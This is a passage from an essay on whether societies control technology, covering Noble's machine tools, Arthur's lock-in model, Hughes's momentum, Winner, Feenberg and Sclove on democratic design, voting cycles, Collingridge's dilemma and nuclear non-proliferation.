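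A nineteenth-century case separates the motives more clearly. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) describes the moulding machines that Cyrus McCormick II installed at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s for about $500,000. Unskilled men could run them, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. McCormick gave up the machines after three years, and by then he had broken the union of skilled moulders. Cheaper castings cannot have been his reason for keeping the machines that long, though a weaker union may have saved him money later.

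Managers who bought numerically controlled machine tools got less control than they expected. Cutting tools wear down and castings vary, so operators had to keep adjusting the machines with dials. They also used the dials to slow the work, often to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed, and some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Firms that had put unskilled workers on the machines soon decided against it.

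Noble compared two factories that made similar products with the same type of computerised machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely changed the programs to make the work safer or the parts better, and a programmer then approved the changes. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired computer scientists in 1971 to study such systems, and had won the right to take part in decisions about them. Noble says that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway, but one such factory is enough to show that the machines could be used without Lynn's restrictions.

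The Society for the History of Technology describes the reception of Noble's later book on the subject as "distinctly polarized". B. Kuttner, who ran a tool company, objected in an exchange of letters with the journalist James Fallows that big aerospace firms accounted for fewer than 10 per cent of numerical-control installations. In an ordinary workshop, he wrote, the machinist who learned to program rose "from bee to architect". Fallows admired Noble's history but doubted his suggestion that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skill. Both objections concern what happened to workers and do not address why the Air Force's contractors had preferred numerical control. The 1979 essay had already reported that most operators kept their skills.

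### How an early lead becomes permanent

Once numerical control was ahead, engineers kept improving it, which made record-playback look worse by comparison. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modelled how such a lead can grow when technologies improve as more people adopt them.

In a small version of his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. Each buyer is equally likely to be a fan of A or a fan of B, and values the designs as follows.

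| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Fan of A | 10 | 9 |
| Fan of B | 7 | 10 |

Each earlier sale of a design adds 1 to its value, perhaps because more shops stock its parts. B would make the better standard because one fan of each design would together get 19 if both used B but only 17 if both used A, not counting the value added by earlier sales.

At first, all buyers choose their favourite. Once B is two sales ahead, fans of A also buy B, because 9 + 2 is more than 10. Once A is four sales ahead, fans of B also buy A, because 7 + 4 is more than 10. After either point, every buyer chooses the leader, so the lead keeps growing.

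A's lead rises or falls by one with each sale, with equal probability, until it reaches +4 or −2 and the contest ends. The chance of reaching +4 first is 2/(2 + 4), so A, the worse design, wins one time in three. On average, the contest lasts only 4 × 2 = 8 sales. A subsidy of 5 for B would have decided it at the start, but the same subsidy would make no difference after A has sold another thousand copies.

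This result depends on the benefit of having more users continuing to grow. If that benefit stopped at 2, fans of B would never buy A, and the worse design could not take the whole market. *Path Dependence* gives railway gauges as a case where the number of users matters a great deal, since a railway gains from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to.

Arthur called the outcome lock-in. He also showed that expectations can make it worse, because buyers who believe A will win have a reason to choose it before it leads. In such a market, a company may make its product win by persuading people that its success is inevitable. Early sales need not depend on luck. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said that the company based its launch of the programming language Java on Arthur's ideas.

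In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of how an early design can become locked in. On early typewriters, the metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck neighbouring ones in quick succession, and the QWERTY layout reduced the problem. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it, and the layout stayed after better machines stopped the jamming. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, although in US Navy tests cited by David, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within about ten days.

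Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that this was a fable. They found the Navy's tests badly controlled, and pointed out that Dvorak was a naval officer at the time and may have been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists who switched to his layout needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed. Further training then helped typists who had stayed with QWERTY more than those who had switched. A sceptical account on FindLaw sets a stricter test, under which lock-in is harmful only if people know of a better alternative and could switch without high costs, and QWERTY seems to fail it.

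This weakens the claim that markets make costly mistakes, but it gives determinism much less support. If the two keyboards are about equally good, technical merit can't explain why almost everyone uses one of them. It can also be unclear what "better" means. IIASA, the Austrian institute where Arthur developed his theory, describes the Beta videotape format as technologically better than VHS, which beat it in the market. But early VHS tapes could hold a whole film and early Beta tapes could not, so people who wanted to record films had good reason to consider VHS better.

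Railway gauges are a clearer case of a superior design losing to a more common one. In official trials in 1845, trains on Isambard Kingdom Brunel's seven-foot gauge outperformed those on the narrower gauge. But Britain had about seven times as much narrow track, and in 1846 Parliament made the narrow gauge the standard for most new lines. Parliament chose this outcome deliberately, whereas nobody chooses the outcome in Arthur's model. Path dependence is therefore good evidence that technology doesn't follow a fixed course, but poor evidence that people control the course it takes.

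### Systems that gather momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a middle position in a 1994 essay that Johnson also reprints. He thought constructivists explain young technologies well and determinists explain mature ones. As a large system grows, money, skills and interests gather around it, and it becomes harder to change. Hughes called this technological momentum. His definition of a "system" included people and organisations as well as equipment, so he was not claiming that machinery alone drives society.

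The German chemical company BASF is one of his examples. During the First World War it built enormous plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertiliser, using very high temperatures and pressures. After the war it could not sell all they could produce, and its specialists had too little to do. Managers looked for other products that needed the same equipment and knowledge, starting with methanol and then investing heavily in making petrol from coal. When the Nazis came to power and wanted to depend less on imports, the government contracted for large amounts of this petrol. At each stage managers were trying to use what they already had, and nothing about nitrogen chemistry made the outcome necessary.

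Momentum thus involves more than lock-in. Arthur's buyers stay with a design because it is worth more to them, whereas Hughes describes people who find new work for a system because their careers depend on it. Some do this deliberately. After the Second World War, many scientists expected the United States to stop making atomic bombs, but General Leslie Groves expanded the uranium plants, founded laboratories and paid for university research, which gave many more people a stake in continuing.

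A system with momentum can still change direction. American carmakers began to build smaller and cleaner cars in the 1970s, after the 1973 oil embargo raised the price of petrol, buyers turned to compact imports, and environmentalists won new laws. Hughes concludes that people can redirect a mature system if they put pressure on several parts of it at once. He thinks this is easier early on, before interests have formed around the system. But that is also when people know least about the consequences, as the Skolt herders discovered with the snowmobile.

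Hughes's idea of momentum could easily become circular. If historians infer momentum from a system's survival, they can't then use it to explain why the system survived. They would need to measure it beforehand, for instance by the capital invested and the number of specialists employed, and check whether systems with more of it are harder to change. Hughes's cases suggest that they are, but he chose them to illustrate the idea.

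### Politics in the design

Constructivists mostly study where designs come from, but Langdon Winner wanted equal attention to their effects. In his 1980 essay, he compared technologies to laws because both set rules that people may live under for generations. He distinguished flexible technologies, whose political effects depend on the design people choose, from inherently political ones, which may require a particular kind of authority whatever their design.

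The mechanical tomato harvester is a flexible technology. University of California researchers developed it from the late 1940s, and breeders created tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. The harvester cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner accepts that nobody plotted this. The researchers had worked for decades on problems that mattered to large growers, so large growers were likely to gain from the result. Buildings that wheelchair users can't enter also cause harm without malice, and later designers could correct it.

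Winner's most famous example is of a deliberate design. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's public building from the 1920s, had about two hundred low bridges built over the parkways of Long Island. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who had no cars and might have visited his park at Jones Beach.

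Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts*, concluded that this story is "counterfactual". Parkway rules already kept out buses and trucks, as they did elsewhere in the United States, and buses could reach the beach by other roads. The bridges are low, and Latour (2022) mentions that trucks and buses still hit them. The historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges and found that those on one of Moses's parkways average more than a foot lower than those on comparable roads north of the city. That makes Caro's account of Moses's motive more plausible. But if the rules already excluded buses, the bridges made little difference to who could reach the beach unless the rules changed.

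Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) reinterpret the case as being about how structures arrange a shared world where people can meet as citizens, and they apply the same idea to social media algorithms. This reading does not depend on Moses's intentions, but it still needs evidence that the bridges kept people apart. The tomato harvester and the inaccessible building are safer examples of Winner's general point, because their effects are clear and the motives behind them hardly matter.

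Winner's argument about inherently political technologies begins with Friedrich Engels, who told anarchists in 1872 that a cotton mill would need strict authority even after a revolution, because its tasks have to fit together and its hours depend on the steam engine. Winner tests such claims by asking whether the technology requires a certain kind of authority or merely suits it, and whether that authority stays within the workplace or spreads to the rest of society. He thinks the atomic bomb clearly requires a strict chain of command, though a democracy can try to confine that authority to the people who handle the bomb. Solar power suits local control but doesn't guarantee it.

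Engels's mill is a weaker case than the bomb. Spinners must start work together, but Engels himself allowed that they could vote on the time. He proved that complex production needs rules that bind everyone, which is compatible with the workers making those rules. Kongsberg supports this, because its operators coordinated demanding work while controlling more of it than managers at Lynn thought possible. Winner adds that appeals to practical necessity tend to silence other arguments. For example, anyone who asks for more democracy on a railway will be told that a railway can't be run that way.

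### What constructivism leaves out

In his 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner criticized the constructivists for explaining how a technology arose and then losing interest in what it does to people. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A researcher who follows the participants in a dispute will miss anyone too weak to take part, such as the farmworkers who had no say in the tomato harvester. Because constructivists avoid judging between the groups, they have little advice for anyone who wants better technology.

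Pinch and Bijker could reply that their method allowed for power from the start. They tell researchers to describe a group's economic strength where it matters, and they counted women as a relevant group even though few could ride a high-wheeler. But their bicycle study left the link between these groups and wider society mostly for later work. Paul Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, also doubted that they could deal adequately with conflict between groups, and Klein and Kleinman want to add social structures to the theory. The omission matters because groups with equal technical insight may have very unequal budgets. The machinists Noble studied understood metal better than the engineers did, but they had no budget to match the Air Force's $62 million.

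Bijker gave power a larger role in his later work, and argued that showing people that a technology could have been different is politically useful in itself. In a 1996 study, Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline answered the criticism that constructivists stop studying a technology once its design has settled. They described how American farmers in the early twentieth century jacked up their cars and used the back wheels to drive washing machines and farm equipment, which the makers had not planned. French users of Minitel, a state-sponsored information terminal, used it to chat. These cases show that users can find new purposes for a finished product, but people who never wanted the product may not have that opportunity.

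Dafoe's point about scale also counts against constructivism, because real choices in small cases do not show that societies can choose their overall course. Pinch and Bijker also recommend studying controversies, because disagreement reveals the alternatives, and this leads constructivists to cases in which people had a choice. The choice between bicycle designs, for example, did not put any country at risk of conquest. To answer Dafoe, constructivists would need cases in which a society under severe military or economic pressure took a different path and prospered.

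Noble's history of machine tools comes closer to such a test. The Air Force wanted faster aircraft because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and those aircraft needed parts that record-playback could not make. This fits Dafoe's theory well. A constructivist can answer that the rivalry explains why someone automated the cutting of complex parts, but leaves unexplained much that mattered to the workers. The factories at Lynn and Kongsberg both served military customers, so competition helps explain why both bought numerically controlled machines, but it does not explain why only one let its operators change the programs.

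## The case for making technology answer to the public

The operators at Kongsberg could change their machines' programs because their union had won a say in how the factory used computers. Andrew Feenberg thinks that everyone who has to live with a technical system should have a say of this kind. His argument has three premises:

1. Technical systems govern daily life much as laws do.
2. Efficiency does not settle how engineers design these systems, so somebody's values do.
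3. People who have to live under rules of this kind should have a say in making them.

Feenberg supports the comparison with laws by claiming that the people who run technical systems, such as corporate leaders, engineers and doctors, have more control over how cities grow and how people live than all the institutions of government put together. This is an exaggeration, since governments license doctors and approve city plans. But the argument requires only that technical decisions bind people who did not make them, and they often do, as when commuters have to follow a road layout just as they have to obey a speed limit.

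His best evidence about efficiency is the steamboat boiler, the first technology the United States regulated. Boilers often burst, and after several deadly accidents in 1816, Philadelphia asked experts how to make them safer. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society, recommended changes in the 1830s, but boilermakers and shipowners resisted, and Congress passed no effective law until 1852. By then about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. Once builders had to fit safety valves and thicker walls, the accident rate fell dramatically. Engineers had been able to build either kind of boiler for years, so the choice depended on how much to spend to protect passengers' lives, which could not be decided on technical grounds.

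Feenberg calls the result a new "technical code", meaning the social values built into a technology's accepted design standards. Once a code has settled, nobody thinks of a boiler's thick walls as optional, and a builder who makes them thinner to save money commits a crime. Feenberg concludes that safety and environmental rules don't really trade prosperity for some other good, because designers usually find a way to have both. He goes too far, because thick walls still use more iron even when people no longer count the cost, and his examples are mostly reforms that worked.

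The premise about having a say is the hardest to defend, because being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to take part in it. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but that doesn't give the men a right to vote on whom she marries. Feenberg therefore needs a narrower principle, perhaps that people deserve a say in a system when it puts their basic interests at risk and they can't easily avoid it. The boilers meet this test. In a large country with few paved roads, many travellers had no good alternative to the steamboat.

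### Terminals, drug trials and kerbs

Feenberg uses the term "democratic rationalization" for a design change won by the people a technology affects. He chose the term to contradict Max Weber, for whom rational organisation meant control from above.

One of his cases is the Minitel. The French telephone company wanted to bring households into the information age by giving them access to databases. It made the terminal look like part of the telephone so that it would not remind anyone of the office. Some users concluded that they ought to be able to talk to each other on it. Soon many were using it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, company and sex.

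AIDS patients changed how medical researchers ran drug trials. Researchers had admitted only as many people as the statistics required, given some of them a placebo, and turned away anyone who had been in a trial before. They meant these rules partly to protect desperate people from false hopes, but AIDS patients had no cure to wait for and wanted to take the risk. Many already knew each other through the gay rights movement, so they could act together, and they won wider access to experimental drugs. Feenberg argues that a trial is one of the few kinds of care medicine can offer people it can't cure. The patients used the medical profession's ethical code, which tells doctors to care for the sick, to change its technical code.

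But future patients need trials that show reliably whether a drug works. AIDS activists divided over this in 1994. The Treatment Action Group opposed early approval of the drug saquinavir because it wanted a larger trial first, while other activists wanted the drug at once.

Feenberg's third case is access for disabled people. Planners could build pavements without ramps as long as everyone regarded disability as a private problem. Disabled people organised and won laws that made access a right, and taxpayers then had to pay for it. Sclove (1994) adds in *Democratizing Technology* that their lobbying proved buses and trains could take wheelchairs, despite claims to the contrary, and that the same designs suit shopping carts and baby carriages.

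Ramps created a new problem for blind people with canes, who use the kerb to find the edge of the road. Many cities now lay textured paving at crossings, which warns blind pedestrians and lets wheelchairs pass. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, borrows the word "concretization" for designs that combine the goals of different groups. His own example is the electric car, which can satisfy both commuters and environmentalists.

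### Which interests count

The philosopher Gerald Doppelt agrees that Feenberg has shown that technology could be designed differently, but doubts that he has shown how it should be designed. In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, Doppelt imagines office workers who win safer or pleasanter equipment, which causes other people to lose their jobs or consumers to lose a basic service. The workers have gained power over technology, but this may not be a gain for democracy, so Feenberg needs a standard for deciding which interests should prevail.

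Doppelt's own standard for whether a change is democratic is equality. Ramps were a democratic change because they let disabled people exercise the same rights as everyone else. They would have been democratic even if officials had installed them unprompted, although disabled people gained further recognition by demanding them. The AIDS campaign meets the standard because it raised the standing of a despised minority. Minitel does not, because customers only found a new use for a product, which the company then sold to them.

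Doppelt also finds an inconsistency in Feenberg. German and Scandinavian unions won some control over workplace technology, but Feenberg was disappointed because their control led to "no major changes in technical codes". His disappointment is inconsistent with the view that having a say is enough.

In a reply printed with Doppelt's paper, Feenberg appeals to a humanistic tradition in which a good society helps people develop their capacities. He takes his standards from historical events such as democratic revolutions, which showed that the lower classes could govern, and universal schooling, which showed that almost anyone could learn to read and think independently. By these standards, a racist movement is a step backwards however many people join it. He agrees that a good reform imposed from above would be democratic in substance, but he thinks this is uncommon and that people usually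 need power to get good reforms. He also defends Minitel, comparing communication on computer networks to freedom of speech and assembly.

This reply rules out the worst causes but settles few ordinary disputes. Admitting more patients to a trial helps people who are dying now, while a stricter trial may save more people later. Both choices serve human capacities, and we can't choose between them by appealing to equality either, because the two groups have equal rights.

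### Criteria for a democratic technology

Richard Sclove, who founded the Loka Institute to make research answer to social concerns, tried to write a more detailed standard in *Democracy and Technology* (1995). He argues that democratic politics should take precedence over conventional economic reasoning in decisions about technology. He begins with Ibieca, a Spanish village that got indoor running water in the 1970s. Families bought washing machines, and women stopped meeting at the public washbasin, which nobody had thought of as a political institution even though women had talked there about the men and village affairs.

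His criteria ask what a technology does to the conditions that democracy depends on. In outline, a democratic society should:

- balance technologies that people use together with those they use alone, and avoid any that require authoritarian relations;
- avoid work that is meaningless or damages people's ability to think for themselves;
- help disadvantaged people take a full part in political and economic life;
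- keep a technology's harms inside the boundaries of the community that decides on it, and keep local economies fairly self-reliant;
- protect the environment, and keep technology flexible enough to change later.

Sclove applied some of his criteria to computer networks when few people were online. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he warned that networks would violate the criterion of local self-governance if they weakened people's ability to govern the places where they live. They would violate equality if "technorich cronies" could lobby senators from home while their poorer neighbours could not. He also thought networks could help isolated and marginalised people, though Elon University quotes him as doubting that systems designed for this would appear "without concerted democratic struggle". His criteria conflict in the case of AIDS patients, whose network cut across local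 communities but gave them power that few would have had in their own towns.

The criteria concern only democracy, so a technology can fail one of them and still be worth having. Most women in Ibieca would probably have kept their washing machines, though a village that had foreseen the loss could have built another place to meet. Sclove did not expect the criteria to settle such questions by themselves. A summary on Grantome of a Loka Institute project calls them "contestable" and proposes that citizens refine them in workshops, where they would compare several descriptions of future daily life, say which they prefer and plan how to reach it.

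### Who is asked, and what they can refuse

Democratic acceptance means that a society adopts a technology only if the affected public agrees. Sclove thought this agreement was mostly missing. In a book review that Elon University quotes, he describes a "covert politics" inside companies and government offices and a "tacit politics" of the market. People can agree in at least five ways, some of which leave more room to refuse than others.

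| Form of acceptance | Who is asked | About what | Whether they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Anyone who can pay | A finished product at a given price | Buyers can, while alternatives exist; their neighbours can't |
| Voting in a referendum | Eligible voters | Usually one proposal, which someone else wrote | A majority can, and the minority must accept the result |
| Representation | Elected politicians | Any technology, along with every other issue | Politicians can; voters must wait for an election |
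| Deliberation | A small group, often chosen by lot | A broad question, after hearing evidence | Usually not, because the group only advises |
| A share in design | Users or workers, or their delegates | How a system will work in detail | They can often change it but seldom cancel it |

People may use a technology and still vote to change it. Shipowners took the growth in steamboat traffic as a sign that the public trusted their boilers, but politicians also won votes by demanding safer ones. The two were consistent, because passengers could choose only between a dangerous boat and staying at home, and voting let them ask for a safer boat.

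Representation works poorly for many technical questions. Feenberg points out that these questions rarely decide elections, and that voting districts seldom match the networks of people a technical system affects. People with a rare disease, for example, may be spread across hundreds of districts without being a majority in any of them. Sclove cites officials who said that three groups dominated technology policy in the United States: business, elite academic scientists, and the Pentagon together with the national weapons laboratories. He wanted lay members on the government's advisory panels. He also wanted public panels like those in Denmark, where ordinary citizens had spent several days questioning experts about the genetic engineering of animals.

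Workers and users who help design a system can influence details that never reach a ballot, but they usually join after someone else has decided to build it. To reject the system altogether, they also need another way to accept or refuse it.

### Whether agreement means a good fit

Even when the public has agreed to a technology, it may not suit what people value or need, because they may not know what they are agreeing to. In 1923 General Motors began selling a lead compound that stopped car engines from knocking, under the name "Ethyl", which didn't mention the lead. Many drivers bought it willingly because they wanted smoother engines, but that doesn't mean they had accepted lead in the air their children breathed.

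Preferences can also adapt to what is available. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Workers who have never had any control over their machines may say in a survey that they don't want it. The problem is worse if Feenberg is right that technology shapes the world in which people form their goals, because the public's opinion of a technology is then partly a product of that technology. But people who reject a new device may equally have adapted to the old one, so adaptation is a reason to let people try the alternatives rather than to side with the critics. Sclove proposed voluntary local trials, for instance of several packages of electronic services, so that scholars could compare their social effects before officials chose one.

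An informed majority can still choose badly for everyone else. Suppose 100 households vote on an incinerator that saves 90 of them £50 a year and costs the 10 nearest £1,000 a year in illness and lower house prices. It wins by 90 votes to 10, although the losses total £10,000 and the gains only £4,500. Requiring the winners to compensate the losers would expose the problem, because the winners' savings would not cover the payments. Giving the ten households a veto would protect them too, but they could then block an incinerator that did far more good than harm, or demand a large payment for allowing it.

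Some of the people a technology affects have no vote on it. A country's carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, and plutonium in nuclear waste takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Few large technologies could meet Sclove's rule about keeping harms inside the community that decides, and the rule would help foreigners but not people who are not yet born. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales did in 2016 with a commissioner for future generations, but the commissioner can only advise public bodies and has to guess what those people will want.

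### A majority with no settled choice

Voters may also have clear and sincere preferences that don't add up to a single public choice. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785. Suppose three groups of equal size must decide whether to ban a technology, license it or allow its free use.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious voters | Ban | Licence | Free use |
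| Moderate voters | Licence | Free use | Ban |
| Voters who fear monopoly | Free use | Ban | Licence |

The voters who fear monopoly expect licences to go to a few big companies, so they prefer a ban to licensing. The cautious voters agree, and a ban beats licensing by two groups to one. Licensing beats free use because cautious and moderate voters both prefer it. But free use beats a ban, because moderate voters and those who fear monopoly prefer free use. Whichever option the government chooses, two-thirds of the public would prefer another.

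If the options go to a vote in pairs, the order decides the result. A ban beats a licence, a licence beats free use, and free use beats a ban, so the option that enters last always wins. An official who wants free use can therefore have voters choose between a ban and a licence first, because the ban will win and then lose to free use.

Voters can try to outwit the official by voting tactically. If free use is voted on last, cautious voters who vote for what they prefer will end up with the option they like least. They can avoid this by voting for a licence over a ban in the first round, even though they prefer a ban, because a licence will beat free use in the next. But then the result depends on who best predicts how others will vote.

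Deliberation can end the cycle without making everyone agree. Suppose the voters who fear monopoly learn that the law could reserve licences for small firms. Free use is still their first choice, but they now prefer a licence to a ban. With their votes and the moderates' votes, a licence now beats a ban, and it still beats free use. More generally, there can be no cycle if all the voters see the options as lying on one scale, here from strict to permissive, and each prefers options closer to their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Discussion can help people discover such a scale, but it can also reveal a second issue, such as monopoly, and create a cycle.

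Agenda rules can at least stop officials from picking the order to suit themselves. A parliament might fix the order by lot, or always put the existing policy last. Voters could instead give two points to their first choice and one to their second, but in this case all three options would tie. Everyone may accept a decision made under such rules as fair, but that doesn't make the winning policy what the majority wanted.

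### Deciding before the effects are known

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, thought there was no good time to make a public decision about a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. This is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Feenberg concedes that the public almost always intervenes after a technology is in use, so his democratic rationalizations usually come when change is already expensive and slow.

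Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's examples. Once leaded petrol was common, carmakers designed engines that relied on it, so removing the lead meant changing engines and refineries as well. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s. The early history fits the dilemma less well, because several doctors foresaw the harm while change was still easy. They warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would poison the public, but lost the argument.

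Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can reverse cheaply, watch for signs of error, and keep other options open, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Suppose a town can build one large power plant for £100 million or several small ones for £120 million. If the technology proves harmful, replacing the large plant will cost a further £200 million and replacing the small ones £40 million. If *p* is the chance of harm, the expected cost in millions is 100 + 200*p* for the large plant and 120 + 40*p* for the small ones. The small plants are the better choice whenever *p* is above one in eight.

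Collingridge thought that people often know too little to estimate such a chance. The town's councillors can still use the calculation to see how confident they must be before they choose the large plant. It also suggests that a public vote should include a date for reviewing the decision and money set aside in case the public changes its mind.

Some technologies cannot be withdrawn once they have spread, such as a living organism in the wild or a design that thousands of people have copied. Permanence can also be useful. Few factory owners would build near the stations of a railway that anyone could easily remove, because they could not count on the trains.

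### Leaving it to owners

Doppelt's second objection is that much technology is private property. A manager who refuses to buy safer machines relies partly on the owner's right to decide, which Doppelt traces to the philosopher John Locke. Even if Feenberg proves that the existing machines are not uniquely efficient, the owner can reply that owning the factory still gives them the right to choose its machines.

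Feenberg answers that property in practice gives managers "operational autonomy", the freedom to run an organisation without regard to the views of workers or the surrounding community. He thinks appealing to ownership alone seldom succeeds where health, safety or legal rights are at stake. Firms usually add that leaving managers alone is efficient, a claim he has already attacked. His answer describes how such disputes tend to go, but Doppelt had asked who is in the right. It is adequate for boiler codes, since few people believe that owning a boat entitles someone to endanger its passengers. It gives less support to workers who want a share in designing machines that are already safe.

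Libertarians go further than defending the owner's right to say no, and argue that people who agree to trade need nobody else's permission. They think an inventor who injures a neighbour should pay damages in court, but shouldn't have to persuade a majority before trying something new. Libertarians can also cite the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of people's wants and circumstances is scattered among them, and that no committee could collect it. Markets also serve minorities, since a cyclist who wants a recumbent can buy one even if 95 per cent of cyclists dislike them. A vote on the bicycle in England in the 1870s would have included the people who threw stones at cyclists. Most failed products also disappear at little expense, much as Collingridge would want.

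This argument is strong for products that mainly affect their buyers and don't change other people's alternatives. It is much weaker for the car, because a whole town can come to need cars through purchases that were each voluntary. It also fails for leaded petrol, since a child with lead poisoning could never have proved in court whose exhaust had caused it.

### Leaving it to experts

Supporters of expert rule argue that few people have much reason to spend weeks studying reactor design before a referendum, since one vote hardly ever decides the result, yet their mistakes affect everyone. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares ignorant voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, a verdict nobody would accept just because all the jurors had taken part.

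Sensible advocates of expert rule want the public to set society's goals and independent agencies to find the means, publish their reasons and correct their errors. Airline passengers don't vote on how strong a wing must be, and flying is very safe. Experts with secure jobs may also protect future generations and unpopular minorities better than politicians who face an election next year.

Feenberg accepts part of this. He wants the public to challenge experts rather than replace them, and he cites the anti-vaccination movement as an example of the public getting things wrong. But he doubts that goals can be separated so neatly from means. Engineers could tell Congress how to build a safer boiler, but not how many deaths would justify the expense. Experts who work for a company also apply their knowledge to the company's goals.

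Flint, Michigan's water supply is a good test of both views. In 2014 the city switched water sources to save money, and for more than a year officials insisted that the water was safe. Residents could see and smell that something was wrong. Feenberg recounts that a scientist helping them tested the water and found lead. The residents needed an expert to identify the lead, but the expert would have had no reason to test their taps if the residents had believed the officials.

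## Have societies ever refused or redirected a technology?

Giving the public a say over technology matters only if public decisions can last. If every country that refuses a technology adopts it a few years later anyway, refusing does little more than delay it.

A society can refuse a technology outright, or delay it for so long that most of the people who made the decision never see it. It can also limit the technology's use, as most armies have done with poison gas since 1918, or change its design, as Congress did with the steamboat boiler. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that they can forgo one that offers large and quick advantages. Limits on use therefore don't contradict their claim, though a limit may be all that the public wanted.

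### Which cases to count

A historian's choice of cases can determine the answer. Suppose that governments face 1,000 tempting technologies in a century, try to restrain 50 and succeed with 30. A historian who studies only the attempts at restraint will report a success rate of 60 per cent, while one who studies all 1,000 technologies will report that societies refused only 3 per cent. The choice of dates matters too. A historian who ended a study of Japan's restrictions on firearms in 1850 would describe a policy that had lasted more than two centuries, but extending the study to 1870 would take in the policy's collapse.

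A determinist can also dismiss awkward cases by saying that the society in question was never a proper technological civilisation. Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, compares this to the man who insists that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when he meets one who does, says that no *true* Scotsman would. Maas considers five standards for deciding which societies count, and rejects them all:

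- Familiar trappings, such as monuments, roads and a standing army. This makes the argument circular, because societies chosen for having the same things will appear to have converged on them.
- Lasting art. This favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushans put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, and lightning burned them down.
- The welfare of the population. This would exclude oppressive societies, many of which had important technologies.
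- Survival against rivals. This leaves out societies that did well for centuries and then had bad luck.
- Contribution to the industrial revolution. Historians disagree about whether that revolution depended mainly on coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement, so nobody can say which earlier inventions led to it.

Maas concludes that researchers should include premodern societies and weigh each case on its merits. This is the most defensible standard. Robert Heilbroner, returning to the subject of determinism late in life, thought that technical change followed a clearer path under capitalism, where an "economic force field" guides it, than in ancient China or Rome. That is a good reason to give Rome less weight when judging what a modern country can refuse, but not to exclude it. Maas agrees that recent cases can teach us more.

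### The substitutes test

According to Barnett and colleagues, societies can keep restraining a technology if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or if the technology's advantage is small or slow to arrive. Otherwise, restraint will fail. A counterexample would be a society that has gone without a technology it could have had, even though the technology offered a large, quick advantage and had no good substitute.

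Nuclear power has been cited as an example of a technology that is easy to refuse. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants, and both remain rich industrial countries. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection of cases by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that the countries that turned away from nuclear power forgo $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Even the higher figure is about 0.2 per cent of Germany's annual output. But the same estimate also includes 1,000 to 10,000 lives lost a year. Coal may be a good substitute for the company that sells the electricity, but its smoke harms the people who breathe it, so whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on whose interests one counts.

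### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and point out that many countries built them. Early forecasters expected far more to do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make a bomb had yet resisted the temptation, but he was generalising from very few countries. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

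In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud traces Kennedy's forecast to a secret study naming eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

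Some of the countries without nuclear weapons once considered building them. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek reviewed every known case and found that some 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one and ten had acquired deliverable weapons, which means about two-thirds of those that explored a programme never acquired such weapons.

A determinist can reply that many of these countries could rely on another country's bomb instead. The United States promised to defend Germany and Japan, and made it clear that they should not build their own. This reply is fair for America's allies but weaker for Sweden, which was neutral, had the engineers and the reactors, and gave up its plans in the 1960s. Swedish leaders may have expected American help anyway, but they had no public guarantee of it, which made it a poor substitute for their own weapon.

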